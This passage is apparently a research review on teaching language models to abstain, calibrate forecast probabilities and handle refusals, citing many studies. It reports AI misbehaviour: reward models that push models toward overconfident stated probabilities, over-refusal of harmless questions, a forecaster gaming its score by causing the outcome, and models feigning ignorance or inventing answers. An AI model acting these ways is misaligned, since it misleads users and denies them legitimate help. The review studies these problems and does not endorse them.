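The threshold is still t, because all three rewards shrink by the same factor. At a threshold of 0.9, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −9 when b is 0, compared with 0.1 and −0.9 when b is 1. RLEC raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training. The large early differences teach the model to tell thresholds apart, and the smaller later ones keep training stable.

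When He and colleagues held b at 1, the model did not learn to distinguish thresholds, even though the incentive was correct. With b at 1, right and wrong answers are always one point apart, so a group without abstentions looks the same at every threshold. Terven and colleagues used the same reward to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered its coverage by only 2.0 percentage points, about the same as for a control model whose reward ignored the stated threshold. However, each of their runs used only 504 questions, so they may have been too short.

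RLEC taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to respond to the stated threshold. Across eight benchmarks in maths, science and general knowledge, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the average abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When the prompt set the threshold to zero, the model was about as accurate as one trained only for correctness. On competition maths, where thresholds were tested 0.01 apart, the response was fairly smooth and continued up to 0.95, although the training thresholds went no higher than 0.9.

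An accuracy of 81% is still below the 90% requested, and the shortfall was much larger on obscure facts. He and colleagues averaged the shortfall over ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, the average was 38 percentage points, compared with 45 for a model that never gave a right answer.

The explanation for the earlier failures also seems incomplete. Restoring the division made the model ignore thresholds again, which is strong evidence that the division did harm. But Mohamadi and colleagues didn't use the division either, and their single model still barely responded to the stated penalty. The schedule for b has weaker support. Models trained with b fixed at 0 or 0.5 ended with slightly better average scores than the model trained with the schedule, though with slightly lower accuracy when forced to answer. Because He and colleagues trained each version only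 once, differences this small could be chance.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

The alternative is to have the model report a probability and let a simple program hide any answer whose probability is below the threshold. Raising the threshold then never brings back an answer that a lower threshold hid, so the inconsistencies that Moon found can't occur.

Wu and colleagues switched to this approach after their first one failed, and trained the model with essentially the RLCR reward. They tested it on 100 very hard maths problems, counting a decision as good if the system released a correct answer or hid a wrong one. With a threshold of 0.5, 78% of its decisions were good, compared with 39% for a model trained only for correctness. The two models were about equally good at the maths.

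Applying a threshold externally to a model's stated confidence can help even without training. When Wang and colleagues did this with their ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, every model's score improved at penalties of 10 or more. None reached zero, the score for always abstaining, because their stated confidence was too inflated. Gemini 3 Flash's confidence averaged 89%, with a calibration error of about 0.5.

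He and colleagues compared RLEC with RLCR, counting any RLCR answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold t as an abstention. A correct answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. The table shows the average score over all questions and ten thresholds.

| Model size | Method | Accuracy when forced to answer | Score | Average shortfall from the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
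| 4 billion | RLCR | 57.4% | 0.235 | 9.0 points |
| 4 billion | RLEC | 57.4% | 0.214 | 1.3 points |
| 30 billion | RLCR | 64.2% | 0.236 | 2.5 points |
| 30 billion | RLEC | 64.1% | 0.261 | 0.1 points |

The smaller RLCR model had the better score, and it apparently broke the threshold more often almost certainly because it was silent at 0.9 rather than overconfident. He et al. count accuracy as zero when a model answers nothing, so a model that met every threshold up to 0.8 and answered nothing at 0.9 would have an average shortfall of 0.9/10, or exactly 9.0 points. The RLCR model has this shortfall on several benchmarks.

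At the larger size, RLEC did better than RLCR on both measures. Its advantage came from the three knowledge tests, while RLCR scored slightly higher on four of the five maths and science tests. On the two hardest knowledge tests, both methods still scored lower than abstaining on every question would.

RLEC was better at abstaining as often as the threshold required, but it was not clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the two larger models answered the same share of questions, they made similar numbers of errors. Correcting RLCR's stated probabilities before applying the threshold might have achieved much the same result as RLEC, but He and colleagues didn't try it. They did find that the RLCR model stated its confidence only in steps of 10%, which limits the outside method because thresholds of 0.82 and 0.88 would hide exactly the same answers.

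### A separate judge of answers

The probability doesn't have to come from the model that writes the answer. Terven and colleagues had better results with a separate *selector* than with their reinforcement learning. They kept the original Qwen model as the answerer and trained a copy to judge its answers, using 8,000 graded attempts at questions from TriviaQA, a quiz dataset. The selector sees a question and a proposed answer, and produces a score z for how strongly it favours "True" over "False". A further 500 graded answers turn the score into a probability:

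probability of being correct = 1/(1 + e^−(αz + β)).

α and β stretch and shift the scores until they match how often the answers were right. For comparison, the researchers applied the same correction to the original model's scores. The table averages results over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. NQ-Open is a second set of factual questions that was not used in training or correction.

| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA error rate | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open error rate |
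|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's own scores, corrected | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Selector, corrected | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

On TriviaQA, the selector released more answers, and a smaller share of them were wrong. Most of the additional answers came at the 0.85 threshold, where the original model's corrected scores let through only two answers out of 2,000. The selector had to learn to judge answers to achieve this improvement, because stretching and shifting the old scores can't change their order. When the researchers fitted the old scores to the selector's 8,000 graded attempts, performance didn't improve.

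On NQ-Open, the selector scored lower than it would have by abstaining on every question. At a threshold of 0.85, at most 15% of its released answers should have been wrong, but 34% were. It still ranked answers better than the original model did, placing a right answer above a wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 65%. Its ranking therefore carried over to the new questions better than its probabilities did.

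Some of those errors were correct answers that had been marked wrong. Terven and colleagues had used exact matching against a list of accepted answers. A person with AI help reviewed some of the results and found 40 correct answers that the matching had rejected. After these corrections, the selector's score on NQ-Open was just below zero, with an uncertainty range that included small positive values.

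Moon found a similar weakness in an outside threshold based on models' own judgements of their answers. After being corrected with TriviaQA questions, the method released 29% of answers on PopQA, another set of factual questions, at a threshold of 0.75, and scored lower than always abstaining. When it was corrected with PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it was too cautious. Anyone using an outside threshold therefore needs some graded answers to questions like the ones the system will face.

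### Choosing between the two

After training, RLEC needs no separate scoring step or set of graded answers, which makes it simpler to use. It still has trouble with unfamiliar questions, as its results on obscure facts show. A decision made inside the model may also depend on details of the prompt. Moon used supervised training to teach an open model, OLMo 3 7B, to follow four thresholds. The trained model answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, the model went back to answering 93% of them. The RLEC results come from training and testing with the same wording, so they don't show whether it has this weakness.

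None of these experiments used forecasts. In forecasting, an outside threshold also lets the publisher score the hidden answers once the outcomes are known.

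## Do refusal training and human preferences distort forecasts?

The experiments so far trained or tested models mostly against known answers. Chatbot companies also train their models to write what people prefer and to refuse harmful requests. Neither kind of training uses the outcomes of events, so either could change a model's forecasts without making them more accurate.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters compare replies to the same prompt. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices by scoring each reply, usually on a scale where a reply that scores one point higher should win about 73% of comparisons. The developer then trains the chatbot to write replies that score highly. This process doesn't check forecasts against outcomes. A rater in June 2025 who compared "Svyrydenko, 30%" with "Svyrydenko, 90%" could judge which sounded better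 informed, but Ukraine's parliament hadn't yet voted on a prime minister, and the rating would stay the same whoever it chose.

### Extra points for sounding sure

If raters prefer replies that sound certain, the reward model will learn to score certainty highly. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined the kind of comparisons developers use for RLHF and found that raters were biased against text expressing uncertainty.

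In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to each reply from a standard set of comparisons. When two copies of a reply differed only in this number, the reward models they tested consistently rated the more confident copy higher, even if the reply was bad.

A small bias of this kind can distort a probability even if the trainer also uses a proper score. Suppose the reward is the negative Brier loss plus a bonus of b × q for stating probability q. Leaving out a term that q doesn't affect, a model that believes p expects

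−(q − p)² + bq,

which is highest at q = p + b/2. If b is 0.2, a model that believes 60% does best by saying 70%. Without the Brier loss, it does best by always saying 100%.

Leng and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with several versions of RLHF. The table shows its results on a multiple-choice test of common sense. The last column adds the calibration error to the accuracy, which gives the model's average confidence if it was overconfident at every confidence level.

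| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 71.8% | 0.21 | 93% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 76.4% | 0.17 | 94% |
| RLHF with some prompts asking for confidence | 77.5% | 0.22 | 100% |
| The same, with a corrected reward model | 77.1% | 0.12 | 89% |
| The same, with a correction to each reward | 77.0% | 0.05 | 82% |

Ordinary RLHF reduced the calibration error here and on three of the five other datasets. The model also became more accurate on all four, which could explain the lower error without contradicting the theory. Its implied confidence rose by less than 2 percentage points on each of the six datasets.

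The damage was much clearer when a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score and the ordinary reward model scored the replies. Implied confidence then reached about 99% or more on every dataset, and calibration was worse than before RLHF on five of the six. On the common-sense test, the model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 51% of the time, down from 59% and barely better than chance.

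Both corrections helped and had little effect on the model's general conversation scores. In the first, Leng and colleagues trained the reward model to favour high confidence on replies that raters had chosen and low confidence on those they had rejected. The second hides the stated confidence, scores the rest of the reply, and rewards high confidence only if that score is above the recent average. Neither method uses the right answer, so both depend on raters' preferences being a good guide to correctness. The second also has the same flaw as Skylar's pay, because its bonus rises or falls in a straight line with stated confidence. A model that fully exploited it would only say 0% or 100%.

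### Calibration before and after training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provided the best-known early evidence. On part of a multiple-choice exam, GPT-4 had a calibration error of 0.007 after pretraining and 0.074 after *post-training*, the later training stages, which include RLHF. These figures are based on the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters, not on confidence it stated in words.

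Other early work suggests that the models still had the knowledge behind those probabilities. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that a single temperature adjustment, which made all of an RLHF model's probabilities less extreme, largely restored its calibration. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2023) found that the confidence RLHF models stated in words was often better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with about half the calibration error.

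Newer comparisons give more reason to worry about rewards for correct answers than about preference training. Tülu 3's abstention mostly improved with preference training and fell with rewards for correctness. Such rewards also worsened the calibration of Damani and colleagues' model outside its training data. Neither study used forecasts, and Tülu 3's training stages differ in their data as well as their rewards, so these results can't show how much of the overconfidence comes from human preferences.

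### Do raters reward vagueness?

Human preferences could also have the opposite effect, teaching a model to hedge on questions where people disagree. Before an election, a rater who supports one candidate may dislike a forecast that favours the other, while "both candidates have a path to victory" offends neither side and can't turn out wrong.

A cluster of forecasts near 50% might look like the numerical version of such a hedge. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, found such a cluster when they tested four models from 2024 on 100 ForecastBench questions, using 38 prompts. The median and most common forecasts were both close to 50%.

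But the scores suggest that the models were mostly unsure. A calibrated forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25 minus the average squared distance of their forecasts from 50%. The means and spreads that Schoenegger and colleagues report imply an average squared distance of about 0.04, so calibrated forecasts should score about 0.21. The four models scored between 0.208 and 0.227. On average, they were about as confident as their knowledge justified, and moving every forecast further from 50% would not have improved their scores.

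Many of the questions were also close to coin tosses, such as whether a French weather station would be warmer in a week. The models stayed closer to 50% on questions from the economic, financial and weather databases than on those from Metaculus or Polymarket. The prompt encouraging Bayesian reasoning moved forecasts furthest from 50% and worsened the Brier score by 0.03. An average over 100 questions could still hide hedging on a few sensitive ones.

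Some evidence suggests that users dislike verbal hedging too. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary caveats in response to user feedback. The same update reduced "overly declarative phrasing", so users apparently complained about both extremes. Together with the bias against uncertain wording that Zhou and colleagues found, this feedback makes overconfidence the better-supported worry. A developer could measure hedging directly, as in a factuality leaderboard by Cheng and colleagues (2025), mentioned by Ravikumar, that reports how often models hedge and how often they are right.

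### Refusals that spread to harmless questions

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. *Over-refusal* is when a model also refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For example, a model might refuse to answer "Will the president die in office?", an ordinary forecasting question, because it shares words with a threat.

Early chatbots often reacted to particular words in a prompt. For their test *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as one asking how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). A Llama 2 chatbot refused more than a third of them outright. *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2023) examined which words best predicted that ChatGPT would refuse a prompt. "Trump" was among the strongest predictors, as were plural nouns for groups of people, such as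 "girls" and "muslims".

Refusal rates varied a lot even within one family of models. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the smallest Llama 2 chatbot refused 51.4% of questions from opinion surveys, while the largest refused fewer than 10%. These questions were about attitudes rather than future events, and newer models may behave differently.

Newer evidence on military questions is mixed. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, report that current models refuse many legitimate questions on a test written by military veterans. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), another military test, the highest refusal rate was 1.7%, or nine of more than 500 questions. However, refusals tended to concentrate in high-stakes cases, such as when soldiers may open fire or how they must treat detainees. If all nine fell in a topic with 30 questions,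 the refusal rate for that topic would be 30%. A forecasting service that checked only its overall refusal rate could miss such a gap in its coverage of wars.

*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models to predict how favourably voters would view the candidates in the 2024 US presidential election. Claude 3 Haiku answered for Donald Trump but refused for Kamala Harris, often replying that it would not speculate about hypothetical exit polls. The paper suggests that developers may have deliberately made their models cautious about elections.

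That is plausible, but a blanket rule against election predictions should have covered Trump too. Anthropic released Claude 3 Haiku in March 2024, four months before Harris became a candidate for president. The model may therefore have treated her candidacy as hypothetical, and what looks like a policy refusal may be partly due to missing knowledge.

### Why one refusal rate isn't enough

Suppose two models each decline 20 of 100 forecasting questions. The first declines every question about war or elections, however much relevant information it has. The second declines the 20 questions on which it has the least information. Despite their identical refusal rates, recent news would help only the second model, and a change in refusal policy would help only the first.

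Giving a model more information is therefore a useful test. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) did this with questions based on daily news. Without access to recent articles, two Mistral models refused roughly 10% to 30% of true/false questions. Refusals generally became more common for later events and less common when the researchers supplied more recent and relevant information. A ban on sensitive topics shouldn't depend on the date of an event or the information supplied, so many of these refusals probably reflected a lack of knowledge. The form of the question also mattered, since the same two models refused only 1.5% to 8% of multiple-choice questions.

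Changing the prompt can also help to tell the causes apart. In Schoenegger and colleagues' study, 419 of 15,200 forecasts were missing. One of the 38 prompts told models not to give a forecast if they believed they couldn't, and it accounted for 38% of the missing forecasts. About 40% of the forecasts requested with that prompt were missing, compared with 1.8% for the others. These models rarely declined without that instruction. The study counts every missing forecast as a refusal, so the 1.8% could still include both policy refusals and admissions of ignorance.

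How a benchmark scores refusals can matter more than the refusals themselves. Suppose a model refuses 20% of true/false questions and answers 60% of the rest correctly.

| Treatment of a refusal | Model's score |
|---|---|
| Leave it out | 60% |
| Give half credit, as for a coin toss | 58% |
| Count it as wrong | 48% |

Schoenegger and colleagues excluded missing forecasts, while ForecastBench replaces them with 50%. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, refusals pulled the two Mistral models' scores below the 50% expected from random guessing in some months. A reader who saw only those scores might conclude that the models predicted the news worse than chance, when they had declined to predict some of it.

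Turtel and colleagues' training rule for unreadable forecasts would also have penalized a refusal on policy grounds as heavily as a garbled reply. A model trained this way on enough questions about war and elections might learn to answer them all, including any that its developer wanted it to refuse.

### Teaching a model to admit ignorance

Supervised training on "I don't know" can cause over-refusal of a different kind. In *R-Tuning* (2023), Zhang, Diao and colleagues had a model answer a set of training questions, then trained it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where it had answered correctly and "I am unsure" where it had not. A user can treat "I am unsure" as an abstention.

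The method sorts questions by what the model knows instead of how dangerous they sound, so it teaches a very different behaviour from refusal training. But the labels are crude, because a question the model gets right 60% of the time may get either label, depending on one attempt. In *Utilize the Flow Before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) attribute over-refusal after this kind of training partly to very similar questions receiving opposite labels and, like Wei and colleagues, to labels that go out of date as the model learns. The habit of abstaining can also spread to very different questions, as it did from factual questions to school maths in Wei and colleagues' supervised model. And like any abstention, "I am unsure" doesn't show whether the model thinks an event is 60% or 5% likely.

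### How developers now draw the line

OpenAI used to train its models mainly to decide from a request whether to comply fully or refuse. Its *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the training method OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. This method scores the model's reply instead of the request, penalizing dangerous content and rewarding any help the model can safely give. In September 2025, OpenAI added this style of response to its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave.

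This should help with forecasts on sensitive topics. A model asked whether a besieged city will fall within a month could give a probability and leave out anything that would help the attackers. But it could also write three careful paragraphs about the siege without giving a number, and the refusal count would then drop even though the model had made no forecast.

Smaller models may be worse at giving partial answers. Ravikumar describes an experiment by Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) in which models had to rewrite passages flagged as sensitive. GPT-5's answers grew by 110 characters on average and remained useful, while smaller models cut theirs by 50% to 73%. Many of the forecasting experiments in earlier sections used small models, so their answers might lose more content under safety rules than those of the largest models.

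OpenAI's published rules treat sensitive topics and dangerous information differently. The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) tells models never to avoid a topic solely because it is sensitive or controversial, and describes such avoidance as a political choice. Users and developers can't override the hard safety rules, but they can change many of the defaults. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that safety boundaries and calibrated expressions of uncertainty often need different training techniques and fail in different ways. This is another reason to measure them separately.

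OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec in August 2026 and reorganized the whole document in October. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version says that models should be truthful about their uncertainty and should not adopt a particular perspective just because the user seems to want to hear it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave this way. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in practice and contrasts its rules with the emphasis on character in Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

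Under Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, Claude should express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy count as a breach of honesty. Claude may decline a request without giving its reasons, but it should be open that it is declining. If a model reliably followed this rule about declining, a scorer could tell its policy refusals from its admissions of ignorance.

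An exception in OpenAI's October 2025 rules makes this harder. If a straightforward answer would reveal dangerous or confidential information, and even a refusal would give something away, the model should reply as if it didn't know. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user lists the steps of a chemical process to find out whether it would make a weapon, and the model replies that it isn't aware of any such application. OpenAI calls this a lie of omission, ranks it below an ordinary refusal, and expects such cases to be extremely rare in normal use. But when one does occur, someone counting "I don't know" replies couldn't tell the policy refusal from real ignorance.

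## When is silence safer than a forecast?

Suppose a burglar asks how likely a warehouse is to be unguarded on Friday night. A more accurate or better calibrated forecast would help the burglar more, so a system should decline to give one however sure it is. The other arguments for silence are about forecasts that may be wrong, or that change the outcome once people read them.

### Costly mistakes

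*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives the example of a language model that extracts the wrong medication from a clinical note with full confidence, when no later check would catch the mistake. If a correct reading earns 1 point and an error loses 99, the model should stay silent unless it is more than 99% sure. Ravikumar notes that this imbalance depends on the product in use, so better benchmarks won't determine how cautious a medical system should be.

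Silence does the least harm when somebody else can take over. Suppose a pharmacist reads such notes correctly 99.5% of the time, and we deduct 0.1 points per note for the pharmacist's time. Handing over a note is worth 0.4 points on average, so the model should answer only if it is more than 99.4% sure. But if the pharmacist were right only 95% of the time, and somebody had to read the note, the model should answer whenever it was more than 94.9% sure. The right threshold depends on who receives the case as well as on the penalty for an error.

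A pharmacist who can check only 50 notes a day also needs to know which 50 are the most doubtful. The pharmacist can pick them out if each note has a probability, but not if the notes are just marked "I don't know".

The hardest cases are questions unlike those a model trained on, where its confidence is a poor guide. Kotte tested six open models on eight datasets. Their average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% to 80%. They were most overconfident on the tasks they got wrong most often.

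### Conformal abstention

*Conformal abstention* sets the cutoff from graded examples, so it doesn't need the model's confidence to be accurate. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) developed a version for language models in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*. They took one answer to each question, sampled ten more, and used the number that agreed with the first as a confidence score. They then ran the model on n questions with known answers and chose the lowest cutoff that satisfied

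(wrong answers released + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the highest acceptable rate of released errors.

Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, used 300 graded maths problems and a target of 6.5%. The confidence cutoff could let through at most 18 wrong answers, because an error on the next problem would then make 19 out of 301 (6.3%), while allowing 19 could lead to 20 out of 301 (6.6%). If the next problem is added to the 300 and all the wrong answers are ranked by confidence, it can produce a released error only if its answer is wrong and among the 19 most confident wrong ones. If the new problem is equally likely to be any of the 301, the chance of that is at most 19/301.

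The "equally likely" condition, called *exchangeability*, holds if the graded problems and the new one are random draws from the same pool. A useless confidence score doesn't break the guarantee, but it leads to more silence.

The guarantee limits the share of *all* questions that receive a wrong answer, so a system that never answers meets every target. This share is easy to mistake for the error rate among the answers given. On Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems, Chen and Li's larger model originally got 29.3% of problems right and 30.3% wrong. With the cutoff, it released correct answers to 16.7% of problems and wrong answers to 5.8%. That met the target, but about a quarter of the answers it released were wrong.

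The guarantee also holds on average over possible sets of graded problems, so a cutoff based on any one set can miss its target. Chen and Li's cutoffs met their targets in 28 of 36 tests.

Users would usually rather have a limit on the error rate among released answers, but this is much harder to guarantee. Suppose a model is wrong on 44 of 100 questions and at most 10% of its released answers may be wrong. Even if it ranked its answers perfectly, it could release only the 56 right ones and 6 wrong ones, leaving 38 questions unanswered. Kotte proves that any method must abstain on at least a fraction (μ − α)/(1 − α) of questions, where μ is the model's error rate and α is the highest error rate allowed among released answers. On NQ-Open, where his models were wrong 80% of the time on average, a 10% limit would require them to abstain on at least 78% of questions.

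Chen and Li tried to certify the error rate among released answers on Omni-MATH. With their main score, they succeeded in 3 of 72 attempts, each time for a target error rate of 30%. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes several newer methods that address this error rate and adds its own, whose guarantee holds as the number of graded questions approaches infinity.

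Neither kind of guarantee holds when the data changes. When Kotte set cutoffs on one dataset and used them on another, more than 10% of the released answers were wrong in 14 of 16 cases. Terven and colleagues' selector had the same problem on its second dataset. Adjusting the cutoff as results came in didn't fix these failures, but when the data drifted gradually, it cut the number of missed targets from 15 in 25 to 1 in 25.

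Exchangeability is a less realistic assumption for forecasting questions than for maths problems. Next year's questions aren't a random draw from the same pool as last year's, and a single war can decide fifty of them at once.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A newspaper that forecasts a bank run can cause one. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which publishing a forecast p makes the chance of a run

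p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run are all accurate once people have read them, and the bank's finances give no reason to choose one over the others. The Brier score makes matters worse because it favours a forecast of 100%. That forecast raises the chance of a run to 94.6% and has the lowest expected loss available, 0.054, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 10%. A forecaster that understood its influence and cared only about its score would therefore forecast a run with certainty.

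Oesterheld and colleagues show that other scoring rules can make the best report on a yes/no question as close as desired to a self-consistent one, if the forecast's influence is bounded. No rule can do this with more than two outcomes. Silence at least removes the incentive to cause a run, although readers who expect a daily figure may also be alarmed when it is missing.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses occasional silence to remove an oracle's incentive to influence its readers. Its *counterfactual oracle* must always make a forecast, but a random mechanism sometimes hides the forecast from everyone. Only hidden forecasts are scored, so the oracle can't raise its score by influencing readers. The drawback is that it learns to predict what would happen if nobody read its forecasts. In the paper's toy experiment, a company that would have made a profit of 10 made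 13 after the oracle published a forecast of 10, whereas a published forecast of 17.5 would have come true.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who reads the answer knows its premise is false. He proposes reporting a range instead, so that the system can't choose among several self-fulfilling numbers. Under his assumptions, if the chance of a bank run were 30% with no forecast, the answer would be the range from 10% to 30%, because repeatedly updating the forecast from 30% leads to 10%. A range gives readers more information than silence, but Heitzig acknowledges that ranges are hard to elicit with proper scoring rules, so they are less useful for training.

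Sometimes no single number can be right. Suppose the central bank will lend to the troubled bank if the published forecast is above 50%, and the loan would cut the chance of a run from 80% to 5%. Every forecast above 50% is then too high, and every other forecast is too low. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) suggests forecasting each case separately, which here would be "5% with a loan, 80% without". Both figures stay correct after publication, though only one can be checked against the outcome.

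A warning that prevents a disaster looks like a bad forecast afterwards, because the disaster it predicted never happens. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want this kind of prediction. Silence would protect the forecaster's score but leave the people who needed the warning worse off.

### Two users and one number

The main argument against silence is that people with different stakes need to act at different probabilities. Suppose a river may flood a grocer and a factory, each of which would lose $10,000 if unprepared. The grocer can move the stock for $1,000 and the factory can close for $6,000. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* gives the standard rule for such decisions, which is to take protection when the probability of the loss exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. The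 grocer should act above 10% and the factory above 60%.

A forecast of 30% helps both the grocer and the factory decide. The grocer spends $1,000 to avoid an expected loss of $3,000, and the factory stays open because closing would cost twice its expected loss. The last column of the table shows what a system would tell them if it gave a yes/no answer only when it was more than 75% sure.

| Chance of a flood | Grocer | Factory | Yes/no system |
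|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | should move the stock | should stay open | "No flood" |
| 30% | should move the stock | should stay open | silence |
| 65% | should move the stock | should close | silence |
| 80% | should move the stock | should close | "Flood" |

When the chance of a flood is 30%, the system stays silent and the grocer doesn't get a needed warning. The factory can't tell this silence from the silence at 65%, when it should close. At 20%, the system says "No flood", which is worse than silence because a grocer who trusts it will leave the stock where it is.

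Real users, like the grocer, can often take precautions that cost far less than the losses they prevent. Studies that Richardson cites put the ratio of cost to loss at about 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. These users should all act on probabilities that a cautious yes/no system would report as "no".

Richardson also measured the value of rain forecasts made five days ahead in the winter of 2001–02. A single yes/no forecast was worthless to users whose ratio was below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users, provided each applied their own threshold. ECMWF, the European weather centre that produced those forecasts, reports that its probability forecasts are worth more than its single best forecast at every ratio. Part of that advantage comes from running the weather model many times, which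 the probabilities require.

*U-Calibration* (2023) explains that if forecasts are calibrated, anyone who takes them at face value will have little to regret in the long run, even if the forecaster knows nothing about that person. The grocer, for example, could not have done much better by treating every 30% forecast as some other number.

All of this assumes that the probabilities are accurate and that people read and use them. If the grocer takes 30% to mean "probably not" and goes home, the forecast is no more useful than silence.

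### How people respond to doubt and refusal

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how people react when an AI system declines to answer. Each of 599 American adults saw 18 questions with prepared replies. Half of the answers were true and half were false. In four of the five groups, two or four of the 18 replies were refusals.

People were most satisfied with true answers, but they preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Refusals without a reason averaged about 1.2 on a five-point scale. Giving a reason, such as conflicting information, raised this to 1.9 when there were two refusals, but made no significant difference when there were four. Training a model on ratings like these would teach it to invent answers.

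Participants didn't judge a system's answers to be more accurate when it sometimes refused to answer. In this experiment they were right, since half of the answers were false in every group. A system that refused mostly when it would have been wrong might earn more trust over time, especially if users found out which answers had been wrong. Participants received a flat fee, so believing a false answer didn't reduce their pay.

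Expressing uncertainty in words changes people's behaviour. Nahar and colleagues cite an experiment in which phrases like "I'm not sure, but..." made people less confident in a language model and less reliant on it. Relying less on the model helps only if people do so mainly when it is wrong. *U-Lens* (2026) lists studies that found effects on trust, decisions and task performance, but notes that readers of a long reply still have to work out which uncertain parts matter to them.

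Confident errors can also persuade people. In another experiment that Nahar and colleagues describe, an AI persona made up answers to 52% of unanswerable questions, and users accepted more than half of those answers. This supports replacing made-up answers with either silence or a low probability.

These experiments varied wording and refusals, so they don't show whether the grocer would act correctly on "30%" alone. A publisher who knows the grocer's costs could add "move your stock", but one who serves thousands of strangers has to rely on the number.

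### Keeping a record of withheld forecasts

If a forecasting service says nothing about a bank that later collapses, there is no forecast to grade, so the service can't claim to have foreseen the collapse and its critics can't show that it missed the danger.

Silence can also hide what a model knows. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that when researchers added an "Unknown" option to a logic test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose it for 42.4% of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 78.4% to 53.0%. If its other answers stayed the same, about 60% of those abstentions replaced correct answers, some of which would have been lucky guesses. On medical exam questions, the same model chose "Unknown" only 0.6% of the time, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

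The remedy is to record a private probability even when the public gets no answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) suggests that this probability would be informative. The researchers asked four models for their confidence before giving them any option to abstain, and the ratings predicted which questions the models later declined.

A private log also helps keep the release rule working. Kotte proves that if the data can change in any way, no method that uses only the results of released answers can guarantee a limit on their error rate, unless it never answers. A method that also used the results of withheld answers met the target in all 16 of Kotte's dataset transfers, abstaining whenever it couldn't certify the risk. In medicine, getting those extra results means paying an expert to grade the withheld answers, but forecasters see the outcome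 whether or not they release a forecast.

When a forecast can change the event it predicts, a private forecast is in one respect easier to judge than a public one, because a forecast nobody has read can't have affected the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed their oracle to create this situation.

A log provides accountability only if outsiders can eventually check it. A company that can quietly delete its worst entries has proved nothing, so it needs to give copies of the forecasts to someone else before the events happen. The log should leave out forecasts like the one the burglar wanted, because a stolen log would do the same harm as an answer.

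### Probabilities in training, a release rule in use

A developer can combine the two regimes by requiring a probability on every training question and using a separate rule to decide which forecasts to publish. Chen and Li's experiments support this separation. They trained Qwen models to solve maths problems within a strict length limit. One version earned a point for each correct answer and nothing otherwise. Others also lost points for errors, and one of these could explicitly abstain. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter models at the shorter limit. Its last column gives the percentage right minus the percentage wrong after applying a separate conformal cutoff to each model, with a 6.5% target.

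| Test and training reward | Right, no cutoff | Wrong, no cutoff | Net score with cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, correctness only | 41.4% | 18.9% | 26.8 |
| DAPO, errors cost 1 point | 29.4% | 10.2% | 19.6 |
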